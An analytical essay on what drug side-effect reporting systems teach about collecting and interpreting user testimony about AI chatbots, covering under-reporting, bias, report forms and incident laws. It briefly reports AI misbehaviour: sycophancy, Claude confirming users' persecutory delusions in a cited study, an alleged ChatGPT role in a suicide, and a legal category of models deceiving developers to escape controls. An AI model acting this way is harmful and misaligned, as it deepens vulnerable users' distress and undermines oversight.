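# What drug safety reporting systems teach about using user testimonies to judge AI model changes

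## Drug side-effect reports and user reports about AI models

A spontaneous report is an unsolicited account of a suspected side effect, which a patient, doctor or other health worker sends to a drug's manufacturer or to a government regulator. Drug regulators have been collecting these reports and deciding what to do about them since the 1960s, and they know a good deal about how the reports can mislead. Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, now receive something similar. Users write that a chatbot harmed them, that it helped them through a bad year, that it has become worse since an update, or that the company should not have taken it away. Someone has to decide what to do about these first-person accounts, or testimony, as well.

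### Why drug regulators collect reports

Trials before approval cannot find every harm, mainly because they are too small. A new drug may go on sale after tests on as few as 1,500 patients, according to TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), which examined the British reporting system. A trial of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect only if the side effect affects at least about 1 in 500 patients. If it affects 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 14%. Yet if a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have that side effect.

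The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) notes in guidance for its own safety staff that approval also exposes many more people to a drug, including more who have other illnesses or take other medicines. A trial that ends after one year also cannot record an injury that takes three years to appear. Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura (2025) give uncertainty about rare and delayed reactions as the reason for monitoring drugs after approval in *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis*.

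Thalidomide showed what could happen without such monitoring. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1956 as a sedative and reached Britain in April 1958. Its manufacturer promoted it strongly for morning sickness. Doctors in Germany reported the first babies with malformed limbs in 1959. The manufacturer denied any link when it learned that the drug was suspected. The drug stayed on sale until 27 November 1961 in Germany and 2 December in Britain. TSO gives an estimate of 10,000 cases worldwide, more than 500 of them British.

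The warning came from individual doctors. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) recounts that an Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* in 1961 about malformations in newborns. These usually affected about 1.5% of babies, but up to 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. Calculating the higher percentage requires counting both the malformed babies and all the babies whose mothers took the drug. The main weakness of the reporting systems that followed is that they lack the second count, the denominator.

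Britain set up the best known of them. In May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for prompt reports of any condition a drug might have caused. Doctors did not have to prove the link. The committee promised to keep the reports confidential, and health ministers promised never to use them to discipline doctors or investigate prescribing costs. The reply cards were yellow, which gave the Yellow Card Scheme its name. In 1968 ten countries with systems of their own began to pool reports through the World Health Organization, and by 2019 the programme had 165 members, according to *WHODrug*, a history of its drug dictionary.

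### What happens to a report

In the United States, manufacturers must send the FDA the side-effect reports that the rules cover. For most drugs, doctors, pharmacists and patients may report voluntarily, either to the manufacturer or directly to the agency. Britain at first took reports only from doctors and dentists, and the 2004 review recommended opening the scheme to patients. One good reason to include patients is that they often write richer narratives than professionals do, with more about how the reaction affected their lives, as Raschi, Moretti and colleagues found in *Evolving Roles of Spontaneous Reporting Systems to Assess and Monitor Drug Safety*.

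For years the American reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). An adverse event is something harmful that happened during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved the FAERS data into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS is to replace seven older databases, which FDA officials said at the launch together handled about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, foods and other products. It is also to publish reports in real time instead of every quarter. The British reviewers had advised against real-time access in 2004, because the regulator needed time to act on a report and to remove personal details. Anyone who publishes complaints about AI models will also have to choose between publishing them immediately and holding them back for this kind of work.

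Staff first code the reported event in a standard medical vocabulary, and software checks for duplicates, since a patient and a doctor may both report the same event. In 2023 the FDA ran this check on all 28 million reports then in FAERS, but the public version still includes the duplicates.

Reviewers then screen the reports. For a drug in its first three years on the market, they generally look at new reports every week. For older drugs, they concentrate on events they already have reason to watch, and at least once a year they run a disproportionality analysis, a statistical search of all the reports on file for events that make up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

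When something stands out, reviewers write down what counts as a case, then pull the reports that fit and read them. They check whether the event followed the drug after a plausible interval, whether it ended when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge), and whether it returned when the patient started again (rechallenge). They also consider whether another illness or medicine could explain the event, and whether the drug's known action in the body makes it likely. FDA acknowledges that nobody has validated any of the standard methods for judging whether a drug caused an event. Reviewers therefore compare the cases with other evidence, such as prescription data, trials and, where possible, studies of large collections of health records.

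The agency may conclude that the drug does not carry the risk and do nothing. Otherwise it can change the label, require a programme to manage the risk, suspend or withdraw the drug, or gather more data. While it is deciding, it lists the suspected risk on FDA's public web page *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, with a warning that a listing does not mean the drug has the risk.

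Few reports lead that far. FDA's *Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology 2023 Annual Report* counts 2,160,304 reports received in 2023, more than 1.3 million of them about serious events that the drug's label did not mention. The agency opened 206 new safety investigations that year, and FAERS reports helped start or evaluate just over 60 of them.

### What a report can and cannot show

Side-effect reports are good at producing signals, meaning information that suggests a possible causal link worth investigating. They do this best for rare events that drugs often cause and that have few other causes.

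A side-effect report does not show that the drug caused the event. The illness being treated, a second drug, or something else may have caused it. De says in *FDA Drug Topics*, a training talk for health professionals, that nobody has medically confirmed the information in a typical report. But according to FDA, a well-documented rechallenge, or a well-documented case of a rare event that is usually drug-related, can strongly suggest or even establish a causal link.

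Reports also don't give a rate. If 300 people report hair loss on a drug, the risk could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, depending on how many took it and how many lost hair without reporting it. Reviewers sometimes divide reports by prescriptions to get a rough reporting ratio, but prescriptions only estimate how many people took the drug, and the ratio still leaves out unreported cases. Researchers outside the agencies often forget this. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, complain of a growing number of papers in which researchers mistake a high share of reports for a high risk to patients.

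Four distortions make the counts even harder to interpret. Under-reporting means that most adverse events never reach the system. The Weber effect is a claimed pattern in which reports on a new drug rise for about two years and then fall, regardless of the drug's safety, though it does not appear with every drug. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, official alerts, lawsuits or campaigns, without any increase in harm. Notoriety bias is selective reporting of one event for the product that people already suspect of causing it.

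Authors often don't distinguish stimulated reporting from notoriety bias. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, for instance, uses "notoriety effect" for an increase in the number of reports. To see why the difference matters, suppose a drug has 100 reports on file, 10 of them about depression. A television programme about the drug prompts patients with all sorts of complaints to write in, and the file grows to 200 reports, 20 of them about depression. Stimulated reporting like this doubles the number of depression reports but leaves their share at 10%, so it will mislead anyone who tracks the totals over time.

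If the programme was about depression and drew 50 extra reports, all about depression, the file would hold 150 reports, 60 of them about depression, and the share would rise from 10% to 40%. This change in the mix of reports, as well as the total, is notoriety bias. It will mislead anyone who compares this drug's reports with another's. Raschi and colleagues give a real case, in which reports of a dangerous breakdown of muscle went up after regulators warned that statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, could cause it. Their remedy is to study the reports from before the alert.

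### Four kinds of testimony about AI models

User testimony about a model comes in four main kinds. Testimony of harm is the closest to an ordinary side-effect report. A user says that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, gave dangerous medical advice or helped wreck a marriage. Testimony of loss comes from users who depended on a model or felt attached to it, and who suffer when it disappears or changes, as many users of GPT-4o did when OpenAI retired it. In the third kind, users complain that a model's quality has declined and that it has become lazier, less accurate or worse at code. In the fourth, users describe how a model has helped them, often to ask the company to keep it as it is.

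Drug regulators already receive reports like three of these. FDA's definition of an adverse event includes harm from stopping a drug, such as physical withdrawal, and a drug's failure to have its expected effect, so reports of loss and declining quality would both belong in a side-effect database. FDA reviewers also handle reports from patients who switch from a branded drug to a generic and find that it works less well, which is similar to the complaint that an update made a model worse. Reports of benefit are the exception. FDA's formal definition of a signal covers good effects as well as bad, but its safety guidance applies the word only to bad ones.

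A company's options for responding to user reports depend on what it is running. A language model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. The product adds a system prompt (instructions the developer places before each conversation), settings and filters, and sometimes a memory of earlier chats. Modifying a model means changing any of these, often while keeping the product's name. Retiring a model means no longer offering it in the company's app, to outside programmers who build on it, or both. The company normally keeps the weights and could bring the model back. If it has published the weights for download, it cannot fully retire the model, because other people have copies.

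### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

User reports about AI models most resemble drug side-effect reports at the start of the process. Developers test a model before release, but millions of people then use it in ways the testers did not try, some for months, so rare and slow harms will surface late. Reporting is voluntary, and news coverage affects what users report.

In reports about both drugs and AI models, a problem that a person already had can look like an effect of the product. Raschi and colleagues describe a group of blood-pressure drugs that seem, in the reports, to cause low blood sugar, probably because many people with diabetes take them. Similarly, people may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or in crisis. We would therefore expect a cluster of reports about distressed users even if the model were harmless, but this does not show that the model is harmless.

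The largest difference is what the company knows. A drug maker cannot see who took a pill on a given day or what followed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually count the users, identify the version each one had and, subject to privacy rules and deletion, read what the model wrote. It therefore has a denominator for calculating rates, and it can search for harm that nobody reported. But the number of users is a crude measure of exposure, since one person may ask for a recipe while another talks to the model for six hours a day. Logs may also show that a model told someone to quit a medicine, but not whether the person did. And the company that holds the logs is the one facing the complaint, which is a concern given how thalidomide's manufacturer responded to the first suspicions.

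A developer can also give the same prompts to the old and new versions of a model, if it has kept the old version's weights and surrounding settings. Medicine has no test this convenient, because a rechallenge, in which a patient takes the drug again, exposes them to the suspected harm a second time. Reruns should work best for complaints about quality. They help less with harm that built up over months, because the developer cannot return the user to how they were before the conversations began.

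However, a model can change without notice. Even with drugs, which have labels and often lot numbers, patients who take a generic often report it under the brand name, which can leave FDA reviewers unsure which product to investigate. A chatbot's developer can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon without telling anyone. A user who says that the model changed last Tuesday may be right, or may have noticed an old fault for the first time, and it takes the company's records to find out which.

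Drug practice offers the least guidance on judging benefit. Regulators can manage without testimony of benefit because trials measure a drug's benefits before it goes on sale. General-purpose chatbots do not usually go through such trials, least of all for uses like companionship that their makers may not have planned. For those uses, letters from grateful users may be much of the evidence of benefit, and like side-effect reports, they come from volunteers.

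## Collecting reports that can be checked

A report is useful if someone other than the writer can check it. Drug companies and regulators apply a minimum test before they accept a report. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, requires an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. In some regions, an overdose or a drug's failure to work can take the place of the reaction.

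A patient or reporter is "identifiable" if there is evidence that they are a real person. For the patient, one detail such as age, sex or initials is enough. The reporter may stay anonymous as long as the company knows they exist. A social media username is not enough by itself. A claim that twenty patients had seizures doesn't qualify until the company learns something about each of them. The reporter must also have had the reaction or know about it first-hand.

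These rules help reviewers catch duplicates, keep out invented cases and ask follow-up questions. They are at least as necessary for complaints about AI models, because users can copy a forum post about a chatbot many times or have a language model write a thousand convincing variations on it in an afternoon.

A report can pass this test and still be of little use. "My mother took the pills and fell" names a product, a patient and an event, but it isn't enough to tell whether the pills caused the fall. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided*, a study of German reports, notes that missing clinical details can make that judgement impossible. Reviewers need the dose, the dates when the drug and the problem began, any other illnesses and medicines, and the outcome. They also need the date of the report, because a complaint made three years after the event and a week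 after a television programme may have been influenced by the programme.

### What a plain-language form changed

Whether people supply these details depends partly on how the form asks for them. Until mid-2013, American patients used the same form as doctors. One item read "Event Abated After Use Stopped or Dose Reduced?" (Brennan, 2019, *Switch in Adverse Event Reporting Forms Increased Quality and Quantity of Reports*). The FDA then introduced a plain-language consumer form, which asks whether the problem stopped after the person reduced the dose or stopped taking the product.

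Muñoz, Delcher and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a New Consumer Form on the Quantity and Quality*, examined the reports that consumers and health professionals sent directly to the FDA from 2011 to 2015. They checked whether people had completed 15 fields and graded how well each report documented the case. The share of consumer reports that were well documented was 37.8% on the old form and 64.9% on the new one. On the new form, people gave the date they started the product 43 percentage points more often, said whether the problem returned when they restarted it 29.4 points more often, and gave their medical history 27 points more often.

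Muñoz and colleagues also estimate an immediate increase of 499 consumer reports in the month after the change. The monthly total ranged from 521 to 906 before the change and from 726 to 1,349 afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else in 2013 may have contributed to the rise, but another cause is less likely to explain why people suddenly began filling in their start dates. About 35% of reports on the new form were still poorly or only moderately documented.

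The extra 499 reports arrived without any sign that drugs had become more dangerous, so a rise in complaints over time may not mean that a product has become worse. If a developer redesigns its complaint form in the same week it releases a new model, it will struggle to tell which change raised the count.

A longer form is not necessarily better. In *Consumers' experiences and perspectives on reporting adverse drug reactions using digital tools*, people said that compulsory fields and medical terms were among the things that made it harder to complete a report. They also wanted an acknowledgement and feedback. In the instructions on *MEDWATCH Consumer Voluntary Reporting* (2019), a later version of the plain-language form, FDA tells people to send it in even if they do not have all the information, and promises a reply.

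### A report form for AI models

Most of the FDA's questions can be adapted to AI. The consumer form has a box for problems that began after a switch from one maker's product to another's, and a similar box could cover problems that began after a model update. An AI developer can ask for the model version instead of the lot number, hours of use instead of the dose, and the transcript instead of whether the person still has the product. The answers below are invented.

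| What the form asks | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Who are you, and who had the problem? | J.M., aged 41, reporting about himself. Email address given. |
| Which product and model? | Phone app, paid plan. The menu said "Version 5, Auto". |
| Which settings? | Memory on. Custom instruction: "Be supportive." |
| Since when, and how much? | Since November 2025. About three hours a night from February. |
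| What happened? | "I was scared of losing my job. Every night it agreed that my colleagues were building a case against me. I stopped sleeping and ended up screaming at my manager." |
| When did the problem start? | About 6 March 2026 (estimated). |
| Did the model change? | "It used to tell me to go and ask my manager. Then it just agreed with me." |
| What else was going on? | Redundancies at work. Steroid tablets for asthma, 2 to 16 March. |
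| Did the problem stop when you stopped? Did it return if you restarted? | Stopped on 18 March and slept normally within a week. Has not restarted. |
| How did it end? | Two weeks of sick leave. Now back at work. |
| May we read the transcript? | Yes, the chats of 6 and 9 March only. The company may show them to a regulator but may not publish them. |
| How did you hear about this form? Have you reported this elsewhere? | A link in a news story about chatbots and delusions. Not reported elsewhere. |
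| Date of report | 9 April 2026 |

The company should then add what J.M. cannot know: the exact model version, the system prompt and filters he had on those dates, and any changes in the weeks before. It should record these separately from his account. The European Medicines Agency likewise tells drug companies to keep the reporter's own words and to label the company's evaluations clearly.

J.M. may be wrong about the cause. Steroids can cause sleeplessness and agitation, and he finished the tablets two days before he gave up the chatbot, so his recovery fits either explanation. But an investigator can check the transcript to see whether the model agreed with him on those two nights, and the company's records to see whether anything changed around 6 March. Given his answer about the news story, the company should count his report among those that publicity may have prompted.

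With small changes, the form would also work for other testimony. Someone who complains about declining quality should supply the prompt, the answer and, if possible, an older answer that was better. Someone who says a model helped them through a depression should answer the question about what else was happening at the time, since they may have started therapy in the same month.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) offers its own template, which has two features worth copying. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and they describe what the system did before they speculate about why. But the template would suit an engineer better than J.M., because it requires the model version, which many users could not provide. It also has no questions about whether the problem stopped when the person stopped using the system, or how they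 heard of the reporting channel.

### Why solicited reports need a separate file

J.M. wrote in unprompted. If the company had sent him a survey, or found his story during a planned search of social media, drug regulators would call his report solicited and keep it separate from spontaneous reports.

Suppose a developer has 40 spontaneous complaints about lost sleep, then surveys 10,000 users, 600 of whom say they sleep worse than before. If staff add the survey answers to the complaints file, complaints about sleep will appear to have risen sixteenfold, from 40 to 640. Staff will also lose the survey's main advantage, its denominator, which lets them calculate that 6% of respondents reported worse sleep.

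Regulators also make different assumptions about cause for the two kinds of report. Someone who writes to a drug company about a reaction presumably suspects the drug, so regulators take that suspicion as given. Because someone who ticks a box in a survey may not suspect the drug at all, the company must assess whether the drug caused a solicited reaction, and it passes the report to the regulator only if a link is at least a reasonable possibility.

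Reports that follow a news story or a lawsuit still count as spontaneous under the European guideline, and J.M.'s would too. The form therefore needs to ask how he heard of it. Letters that a campaign gathers don't fit well in either the spontaneous or the solicited file and should have their own label.

### How narrow should compulsory reporting be?

A developer may learn of serious harm without any user reporting it, and most proposals for AI would require it to report some of what it learns. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of American reporting systems and compares the design of 11 systems in medicine, transport, cybersecurity and AI. It recommends at first requiring developers to report only a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Users and other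 companies could report the rest voluntarily.

They favor a short list mostly because of workload. A broad duty to report would bring in many inconsistent and trivial reports, and an agency with few staff would miss the serious ones. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, for example. Companies are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can tell what it covers. Gailmard and colleagues would add legal protection for those who report promptly. Pilots similarly gain some immunity from penalties when they report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA. The comparison of the 11 systems describes how they work but does not measure whether the narrow ones catch more harm.

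The objection to a list of reportable harms is that it can only include harms somebody has already imagined. Nobody in 1957 would have listed limb malformations as a harm to report for a sedative. Gailmard and colleagues themselves value the FDA's system because it can pick up risks that nobody specified in advance, and they concede that a narrow list may direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms. Sidhu and colleagues describe proposals to require reporting of all incidents and near misses, partly because harms that look trivial one at a time can add up. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts, could easily do harm of this kind.

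Drug regulators avoid much of this problem by limiting urgent reports by severity. A company has 15 days to report any event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions and disabilities, and unexpected events are those the drug's label does not mention. An AI rule could cover any death, hospital admission or lasting disability that a user or relative attributes to a model. That would be narrow enough for a small agency to handle and would still cover kinds of events that nobody had foreseen.

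It would not catch small harms spread over millions of people, so voluntary reports have to do more than fill gaps. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a literature review which found that about 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from health professionals' voluntary reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

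Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are less specific in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor requested before the state passed its current law. They argue for adverse event reporting because even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious harm, and they expect that existing regulators could act on some of what the reports reveal. They want the rule's purpose to determine the threshold for who must report, and mention computing cost and number of users as possible measures. For user testimony, the number of users seems the better measure, because a cheaply trained companion app can reach a great many lonely people.

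### Databases built from news stories

Without compulsory reports, researchers have relied heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, listed about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports. Researchers have a rare chance to check the database for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days.

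*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two records from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Allowing for late news coverage hardly improved the match. Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort the months into phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

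Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes Teslas driving under human supervision. But minor collisions rarely make the news, and a user's month of bad sleep is even less likely to, so counts from such databases mainly reflect what journalists found worth covering.

California also collects the miles driven, so incidents can be calculated per mile. From late 2020 to late 2024, the database's incident count was flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues propose that expert panels judge which phase a type of harm has reached, after correcting the counts for exposure, delay and media attention. For chatbots, a panel would need the companies to share their usage data.

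### Who would receive an ordinary user's report?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the portal to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the portal to ask for the model version or the transcript.

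J.M. could use the portal, but his case would not qualify. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

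A catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, according to the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably fall outside all four, unless someone could show that it involved a loss of control.

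The public also will not see the individual reports. The contents of companies' reports are exempt from records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

The European Union's AI Act defines "serious incident" more widely. The term includes a death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly, so a severe mental health crisis could count. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report in most cases, 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National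 Law Review, July 2026).

A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system. The Act has a separate duty to report incidents for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the postponement for high-risk systems does not cover that duty. Under both duties the company reports to the authorities, so J.M.'s account would reach them only if the company received it, took it seriously and judged the harm serious enough to report.

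MedCity News' *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that the American Medical Association wrote to three congressional caucuses in April 2026 asking for safeguards on mental health chatbots, including continuous safety monitoring and adverse event reporting. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait*, the association's chief executive, Whyte, calls for a law requiring developers to report serious incidents. Such a law would come much closer to covering J.M.'s case than SB 53 does, but it is a request to Congress and doesn't describe a way for users to report.

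The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. That would cover J.M., but not clearly someone who misses a retired model, finds that a new one writes worse code, or wants to say thank you. Those people can write to the developer if it has a suitable channel. Sidhu and colleagues found reporting channels in the published safety frameworks of only six of the eleven developers they examined, though the others may have channels that aren't described in their frameworks.

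*Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions by Consumers* used databases from two high-income countries and found that reports sent directly to regulators were more complete than those that came through drug companies. An AI company could make the reports it passes on more complete by adding its own records, but a regulator would still need some way to check what the company left out.

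## Estimating how much harm goes unreported

A developer that receives 50 reports of the same harm will want to know how many cases went unreported. Drug researchers' standard method is to search a group of patients thoroughly for side effects, for example by checking everyone on a ward, and then count how many of the cases they find were reported to the regulator. The share that was reported is called the reporting fraction.

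The usual figure for drugs comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies gave 43 estimates of the share of adverse reactions that go unreported. The median was 94%, which means a reporting fraction of 6%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but not in every setting. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In another 19 studies, each covering one serious reaction to one drug, the median was 85%.

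No later review seems to have replaced these numbers. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, which covers reports up to 2021, calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported. Newer studies show how much the fraction varies. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reports in the FDA's database with the number of events expected from the drugs' known risks and use. For statins, the database held between 0.01% and 44% of the expected events, depending on the type of event. For some other drugs it held more than 100%, which can happen because the expected number is an estimate and people also report events that the drug did not cause.

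American vaccine data show the same thing more precisely, because researchers can compare reports with the health records of about 9 million people. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) found in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* that the system captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after seasonal flu vaccine. It captured 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, perhaps because officials had promoted reporting during the pandemic. The fraction also varied between groups of people for the same vaccine and event. After the pandemic vaccine, the system captured about 55% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may explain the higher figure, though that figure is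 based on only five cases.

### Why people do not report

William Inman, a doctor who helped to run Britain's Yellow Card Scheme from its early years, listed seven reasons why doctors do not report side effects, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". They are complacency (believing that only safe drugs reach the market), fear of being sued, guilt at having harmed a patient, ambition to publish the cases oneself, ignorance of what to report, diffidence about reporting a mere suspicion, and lethargy.

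Lethargy and indifference seem to prevent more reports than fear does. In a Dutch project described in *Medical students as adverse drug event managers*, teams of students found and reported side effects that the patients' own doctors had not reported. The doctors explained why in 56 of 65 cases, giving 146 reasons. The researchers classed about half of these as excuses and another 33 as indifference, which included not seeing the purpose of reporting. Only five were a fear of appearing ridiculous, and nobody mentioned lawsuits. Patients have similar reasons. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) lists ignorance, complacency and lethargy among them.

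These reasons have little to do with how badly the drug hurt someone. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis over six years. In this reaction the skin dies and peels away, but the national reporting programme received reports of only 4% of the cases.

Some groups also report less than others. FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting* compares the reports that consumers in each US county sent to the agency from 2011 to 2015. The quarter of counties that reported least sent fewer than 5.5 reports per 100,000 residents over the five years, and the quarter that reported most sent more than 17.6. When the researchers considered all the factors together, reporting was lower in counties with more residents under 18, more American Indian or Alaska Native residents, more people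 with limited English and more rural residents. It was higher in counties with more women, more people over 65 and higher incomes. The number of prescriptions per resident made no difference.

This study compared counties, so it cannot show which individuals reported or rule out that side effects were less common in some places. But the simplest explanation, which FDA favours, is that some people do not know the system exists or are unsure how to use it. An AI developer is likely to have the same problem if its complaint form is only in English and takes three menus to reach.

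### What happens when we multiply

Suppose 50 users report that a chatbot reinforced a delusion. If users report 6% of such cases, there were about 833 cases (50 ÷ 0.06). If they report 2%, there were 2,500, and if they report 18%, there were about 278. The middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates runs from 2% to 18%, so about a quarter of the estimates are below 2% and about a quarter are above 18%.

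The calculation also assumes that the chatbot was responsible in all 50 cases. If 10 of the users were mistaken about the cause, dividing by 0.06 makes the estimate too high by about 167 people.

A single multiplier is even less use for comparing products. Here are two invented models that do exactly the same amount of harm:

| | Office assistant | Companion app for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
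| Users harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of harmed users who report | 9% | 3% |
| Reports received | 90 | 30 |
| Estimated cases if we assume 6% report | 1,500 | 500 |

The office assistant draws three times as many reports, and it still looks three times as dangerous after the correction, because the correction multiplied both counts by the same number. Removing the error requires knowing the reporting fraction for each product separately. The vaccine data show a larger difference in reporting rates than this example. If the pandemic and seasonal flu vaccines had caused anaphylaxis equally often, the pandemic vaccine would have drawn nearly six times as many reports per dose.

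Receiving no reports is also weak evidence of safety. If a model harms 50 people and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

So a developer can use the drug figures as a reminder that 50 reports may represent hundreds or thousands of cases, which is often reason enough to investigate. But it should not publish 833 as an estimate or rank models this way.

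### Who stays silent about AI

No one has published a reporting fraction for chatbot harm comparable to the drug figures. I don't expect this fraction to be constant, because some of the people a chatbot could harm most would find it hard to complain.

People in a delusional episode are the clearest case of users who are unlikely to report harm. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). In one group of conversations, users suspected that someone was persecuting them and asked whether they were crazy, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy. A user who has just received that answer has no reason to complain and may well be grateful. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with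 a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relies on satisfaction scores could therefore mistake some of its worst conversations for good ones.

Minors may not know that a reporting channel exists, and a teenager who has hidden a chatbot relationship from his parents is unlikely to want an adult to read the transcript. When a patient dies from a drug reaction, a doctor can often report it. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) found that under-reporting in Britain seemed to be lower for fatal reactions. But after a suicide that followed months of private conversations with a chatbot, the doctor may know nothing about them, and the family may find out only if they can unlock the phone. Some families then sue, as the parents of an American high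 school student did, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to take his own life.

Other people never suspect the model. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice may think for years that it was a good decision, and may be right. Sharma and colleagues point out that even users who later regret what they did may not go back to the chatbot to say so.

Relatives can fill part of this gap. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions. He has since received many inquiries from users "and especially from their relatives", according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. A form that only the account holder can submit would exclude relatives.

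### Counting from conversations

Some developers have searched their own logs for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates for the people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

- about 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania
- about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
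- about 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two figures into 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so we cannot add them up.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and measured how often real conversations matched. The company warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve. It also accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases, and when real cases are this rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If 100 of a million conversations involve a real crisis, a detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the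 others will flag about 1,090 conversations. The apparent rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates or say whether it had adjusted the estimates for them.

How a study defines a case can affect its estimate at least as much as how it detects cases. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran one classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem made up 0.21% of the total, while those that touched on mental health at all made up 4.90%, about 23 times as many.

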